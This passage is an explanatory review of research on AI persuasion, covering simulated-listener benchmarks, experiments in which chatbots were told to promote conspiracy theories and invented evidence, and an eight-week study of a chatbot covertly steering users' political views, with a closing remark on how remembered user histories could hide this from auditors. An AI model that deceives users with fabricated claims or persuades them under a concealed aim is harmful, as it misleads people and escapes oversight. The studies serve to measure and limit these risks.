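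These listeners are hard to persuade. DeepSeek persuaded 5% to 49% of them, depending on its method and which model played the listener, compared with 65% to 100% success on three older benchmarks. But A Thousand Faces counts a success only if the listener explicitly accepts the conclusion without conditions, so the benchmarks aren't equally strict. The best method, which adjusted its arguments to estimates of the listener's current position, succeeded 5 to 24 percentage points more often than simply writing a reply. This suggests that adapting during the conversation helps, though the method's extra planning may also explain some of the gain.

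Which model played the listener mattered even more. With the best method, the success rate was 49% when GPT-5 nano played the listeners and judged the outcome, and 10% when a Qwen model did. Both models played listeners with the same backgrounds, so much of what looks like a person's resistance comes from the model playing that person.

Zhuang and colleagues also compared full backgrounds with short ones giving only a basic identity and initial view. With full backgrounds, the simulated listeners used about twice as many personal reasons when weighing arguments (4.10 against 2.09). Three graduate students who read 400 conversations rated the listeners' personal reasons as easier to identify than those in an older benchmark. These results show that the listeners use the experiences they are given and that readers can recognize them, but a real person with the same experiences might respond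 differently. The experiments also didn't test how much a persuader gains from seeing the background in advance.

### Why simulated listeners may overstate the value of a profile

Trait matching depends on people with different traits responding differently to the same message. Ψ-Bench creates that difference by telling a language model to act out a profile. If the profile describes someone as practical and focused on results, the model is likely to respond to practical arguments because it has little other information to use. A real person with those traits also has memories, moods, loyalties and reasons that no profile mentions. Reading the profile therefore tells the persuader nearly everything that distinguishes one simulated client from another, but only a small part of what distinguishes one real person from another.

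Evidence from real conversations supports this explanation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recorded how 1,035 people's beliefs changed while they discussed everyday questions with an AI. Four language models then predicted each person's final rating from the transcript and the starting rating. Their predicted changes correlated moderately with the real ones ($r$ from 0.38 to 0.46). Adding the person's demographics and personality scores raised the correlation for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 0.38 to 0.42 but made almost no difference for the other three models. Even the best predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. People's ratings moved by almost 16 points on average, so predicting no change for anyone would have been nearly as accurate.

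Language models' judgments about which arguments work also differ from people's. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, had eight models play Reddit users and judge replies that had or hadn't changed the real users' minds. Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, and their judgments matched one another's considerably more than the real users'. The models tended to favor replies that stayed close to the original post. People responded better to replies that introduced new material. If simulated clients share the models' tendency, a persuader may do better with them by repeating their own profile back to them.

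Han and colleagues checked Ψ-Bench against human data from real Reddit debates. When the debates included the real user's final reply, their judge model ranked a successful conversation above an unsuccessful one 96% of the time. When a simulated client wrote that reply instead, the figure fell to 67% with a profile and 61% without one, where 50% is chance. So the judge can recognize a change of mind once a person has expressed it, but the simulated client only weakly predicts whether the person would have changed their mind.

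The researchers also had five people hold 50 conversations with an AI, then repeated the conversations with simulated versions of those people. Average Effect scores were similar, at 4.94 for the people and 4.77 for the simulations, and the two sets of scores were moderately correlated (0.45). These scores came from the judge model, not the participants. The study did not vary whether the AI saw the profile, so it doesn't validate the 18% gain.

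Some flaws in simulated listeners could understate the gain from giving the persuader a profile. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulators in customer-service conversations. The simulators were too cooperative and gave complete information early on. If a simulated listener gave its reasons this readily, a profile would be less useful, because the persuader would soon learn the same things from the conversation.

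The human and simulated gains are also in different units, so an 18% higher score from a judge does not mean an 18% larger change in opinion. The profiles in Ψ-Bench may contain more useful detail than the opinions, reasons and demographics in the British studies, in which case part of the gap could be real. Han and colleagues' participants wrote profiles of themselves before they talked to the AI. A much larger study would test this by showing such profiles to the AI in a random half of conversations and asking participants how far their opinions had changed.

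## Chatbots that argue for false claims or hide their aim

In the 2024 debunking study, the AI argued against doubtful beliefs, and nearly all of its claims that a fact-checker examined were true. Two studies from 2026 tested how the same technology might be used to spread false beliefs or to influence people without their noticing. An AI instructed to argue for conspiracy theories raised belief in them about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against them. A chatbot that slipped political arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks changed opinions only about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did.

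### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues report four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The procedure was much the same as in the 2024 study, but only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100 continued. The researchers randomly instructed the AI to argue for or against the theory. In both cases the participant's own description became the first message, so the AI could tailor its arguments equally well in either direction. In three of the experiments, the prompt allowed the AI to invent evidence.

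| AI | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, instructed to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

For both unconstrained versions of GPT-4o, the difference between the two directions could easily be due to chance. With OpenAI's standard safeguards, GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as it did without them. After standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, one participant's rating of the claim that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49 to 99.

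None of the experiments had a control conversation. This matters less here than in studies of committed believers, because people who start near the middle of the scale have little reason to drift in one direction.

An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and only 2% as true, yet arguments for the theories persuaded people about as well as arguments against them. This is evidence against the idea that tailored rebuttals work because they are true. People seem to respond to specific evidence that bears on what they have said, and they can't check most of it during a conversation. Committed believers and skeptics might be harder to mislead because they know more about the theory. As in the 2024 study, it is unknown how much the tailoring contributed.

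Costello and colleagues did find one possible advantage for truth. In the experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people moved 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The researchers suggest that promoting a theory persuades many people that it might have some merit, while debunking persuades fewer people but leads them to abandon it more completely. But the scale may explain part of the difference, because the average starting rating was 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

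### Trust and correction

People trusted generative AI more after it misled them. In the same experiment, their trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI promoted the theory and by 0.37 after it debunked it. Participants also rated the promoting AI's arguments as somewhat stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and more informative, and found the AI more collaborative. It probably scored higher because it agreed with a suspicion they already had, while the debunking AI challenged it. Participants considered the two about equally unbiased. Standard GPT-4o received similar ratings. A pooled analysis of all four experiments reports the opposite ranking, and the researchers don't explain the contradiction.

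After the AI had promoted a theory, participants learned that it might have used false information. They then had a second conversation with a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the experiment with the unguarded model, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below that level. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99 finished at 10.

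So an AI can undo the harm, at least under ideal conditions. The correction came within minutes, from an AI that knew which claims had misled the person. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home would rarely get a correction that fast or that specific. For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone the AI had tried to mislead, so nobody knows how long the effect would have lasted without a correction.

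### An instruction to tell the truth

In another experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This barely changed its success at debunking, but when it promoted theories, belief in them rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. The share of its supporting claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations, GPT-4o did not try to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. In the others, it did promote the theory but less effectively. If $x$ is the average rise in those other conversations, then

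$$0.852\,x-0.148\times 14.4\approx 4.6,\qquad x\approx 7.9.$$

Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4 of the 7.3 points lost, and conversations in which GPT-4o didn't try to promote the theory account for the other 3.3. Costello and colleagues emphasize the second cause, but the first seems at least as important. The split is approximate, because the theories GPT-4o didn't try to promote may have been mostly the least defensible ones.

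The two groups were also recruited separately, and the people who talked to the truthful AI were about eleven years younger on average. Age probably doesn't explain the result, because debunking worked about as well in both groups, and the participants in the later experiment with Claude, Gemini and Grok were just as young and were easy to persuade in either direction.

Accurate claims can still mislead. For example, an AI could mention that the CIA once experimented on people with drugs, which is true, to make an unrelated theory about the government seem more likely. The most accurate quarter of conversations in which standard GPT-4o promoted a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. Claude made fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok when promoting theories (41%, compared with 89% and 82%), yet it raised belief the most. Being truthful restricts an AI more when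 it argues for a false theory than when it argues against one, but true claims can still lead people to a false conclusion.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other models, even without an instruction to be truthful. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. GPT-5.2 still tried to promote the theory in 21.4% of conversations, though the researchers describe its behavior as almost complete refusal.

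Across the four experiments, knowing people's traits would have helped the AI little. Political identity, race and age did not reliably predict how much people's views changed. People who trusted AI more changed their views more, in both directions, and frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Knowing someone's trust in AI or how often they use it could help a persuader choose whom to approach, but not which argument to use.

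### What people would post

In the experiment with the four newer models, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to post it. After debunking, the percentage who would probably post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 points, and the percentage who would probably post against it rose by 22.2 points.

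Promotion had much less effect on what people would post. The share willing to post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and did not clearly change with Gemini. With GPT-5.2, it fell by 20.8 points. Even counting only conversations where the AI followed its instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did.

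Private belief moved about equally in both directions, so it does not explain this difference. People may worry about their reputation if they publicly support something that could be false. If real posts follow the same pattern, an AI that misleads people in private would spread fewer false claims than its effect on belief suggests. But these posts were imaginary, and people can act on a belief without posting about it.

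### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to discuss a conspiracy theory. Most people open a chatbot for help with something else, so a chatbot with a hidden aim has to wait for a chance to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much such a chatbot could achieve.

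They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default and Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. After about four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income.
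- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

The model's hidden instruction was to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then explain basic income and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted naturally. The researchers used each person's earlier survey answers to decide which side the chatbot would argue. The instruction didn't mention the person's reasons or require the model to ask for them, so the only tailoring it called for was the choice of side.

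After eight weeks, the stealth group had moved 0.034 standard deviations toward the chatbot's side (95% confidence interval −0.000 to 0.069), which was barely significant in the preregistered one-sided test. The single conversation moved people 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41). On a question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned. The average person had about 18 conversations in which it could have come up, and the chatbot mentioned it in 11% of these, or about two.

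Even these numbers are probably higher than they would be in normal use. Velez and colleagues paid people $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Partway through, they also gave every group news stories and suggested questions that could lead to basic income. They had chosen that topic because economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

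### Why the effect was so small

The chatbot's models could persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. So the explanation must lie in how the chatbot used these models.

Rarity explains part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction could affect opinions only through such conversations, its effect on the people it reached was

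$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx 0.067,$$

close to the researchers' own figure of 0.068 (0.000 to 0.136). This doubles the effect but leaves it about five times smaller than that of the open conversation.

Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a stealth conversation might have happened weeks before the survey. Among people who could have encountered the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, still well under half of 0.36. This estimate is less reliable than the main result because people's own use of the chatbot determined who was in the subgroup. Velez and colleagues canceled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the open conversation's effect faded.

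The hidden arguments were also short. Sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. If persuasion rose in proportion to word count, 54 words would produce an effect of about 0.09, which is compatible with the estimate for people reached. But those people had an average of about 2.7 persuasive conversations. If the effects had added up, the total would have been about 0.25, well above the confidence interval. Either the effects of the brief arguments didn't add up over the weeks, or the arguments lacked something besides length.

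The researchers tested whether the effect accumulated by comparing people whose earlier use suggested many openings for persuasion with people whose use suggested few. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger for people with more predicted openings. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. If each conversation had contributed equally to the small overall effect, the extra 1.09 conversations would have added about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for this experiment to detect.

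Hiding the aim probably didn't make the arguments themselves less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed not to reveal its aim. It moved people 12.6 points when they saw no label and 13.1 when a label identified it as AI. When the label also revealed its persuasive aim and instructions, the shift was only 6.3 points. People who saw this fuller label argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also learned that the chatbot had been told to conceal its aim, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from knowing the aim and how much from learning about the concealment.

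A pilot on Velez and colleagues' own platform also suggests that secrecy wasn't the problem. For nine days, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to make a full case for the mental health benefits of social media whenever a user mentioned the subject. Compared with an instruction to give both sides, this moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the basic income effect. The shift had faded to 0.03 about nine weeks after the pilot ended. Secrecy may still reduce persuasion indirectly, because a chatbot has to keep its arguments short and infrequent to avoid suspicion.

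The remaining explanation is that the stealth chatbot had little chance to learn the reasons behind people's views. Someone who asks for help with a household budget wouldn't normally explain what they think of basic income, and a passing remark leaves the chatbot little room to answer objections. In the open conversation, people could respond to a sustained argument on the subject. If tailoring arguments to people's reasons matters, this should have made the open conversation more persuasive. But that conversation was also longer and more focused, so we can't tell from the data whether tailoring had any effect. An experiment could test this by having some stealth chatbots ask a follow-up question after the remark and others add another sentence or two of argument.

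### Do people have to be willing to talk?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. It estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But it concludes that chatbots posed no great threat to democracy at the time, because it was hard to get large numbers of people into these conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, agrees that being persuasive is easy compared with getting people's attention.

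Survey experiments pay people to take part, so they largely skip the first step of getting people to talk. The conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lasted a median of 14 minutes, which few people would give to an uninvited campaigner. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 targeted voters. Even if a long conversation moved each of them 10 points, the average shift among all targeted voters would be at most about 0.03 points.

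Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and finds no sign of AI persuasion in the election results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. The election results are much weaker evidence than the reply rate, because advertisements aren't conversations and many other things could have moved voters or skewed the polls.

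The reply to this argument is that an assistant such as ChatGPT doesn't have to win people's attention, because hundreds of millions of people already use it every week and choose the subjects themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* also predicts that the risk will grow as more people use chatbots. Even a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election if an assistant produced it across a large electorate.

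The eight-week experiment is the best test so far of whether access to regular users is enough to change their opinions. Its chatbot already had people's attention but changed their opinions very little. A company could try harder to influence users by raising politics more often or training a model to persuade, but users might notice. Even with the restrained instruction, the stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not send significantly fewer messages.

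The experiment provides less evidence about the other part of the reply, that assistants can draw on a personal history. Users could import their preferences and past conversations from other chatbots, but the hidden instruction didn't tell the model to use them in its arguments. Knowing people's opinions and reasons in advance added little to persuasion in the long conversations of the British political studies. A remembered objection might help more when a persuader can risk only 54 words, but nobody appears to have tested this.

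Personal histories could also make hidden persuasion harder to detect. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could regularly send a chatbot the same prompts and check whether its answers become more political. If an assistant argued only with users whose reasons it remembered, an auditor using a new account might never see those arguments.
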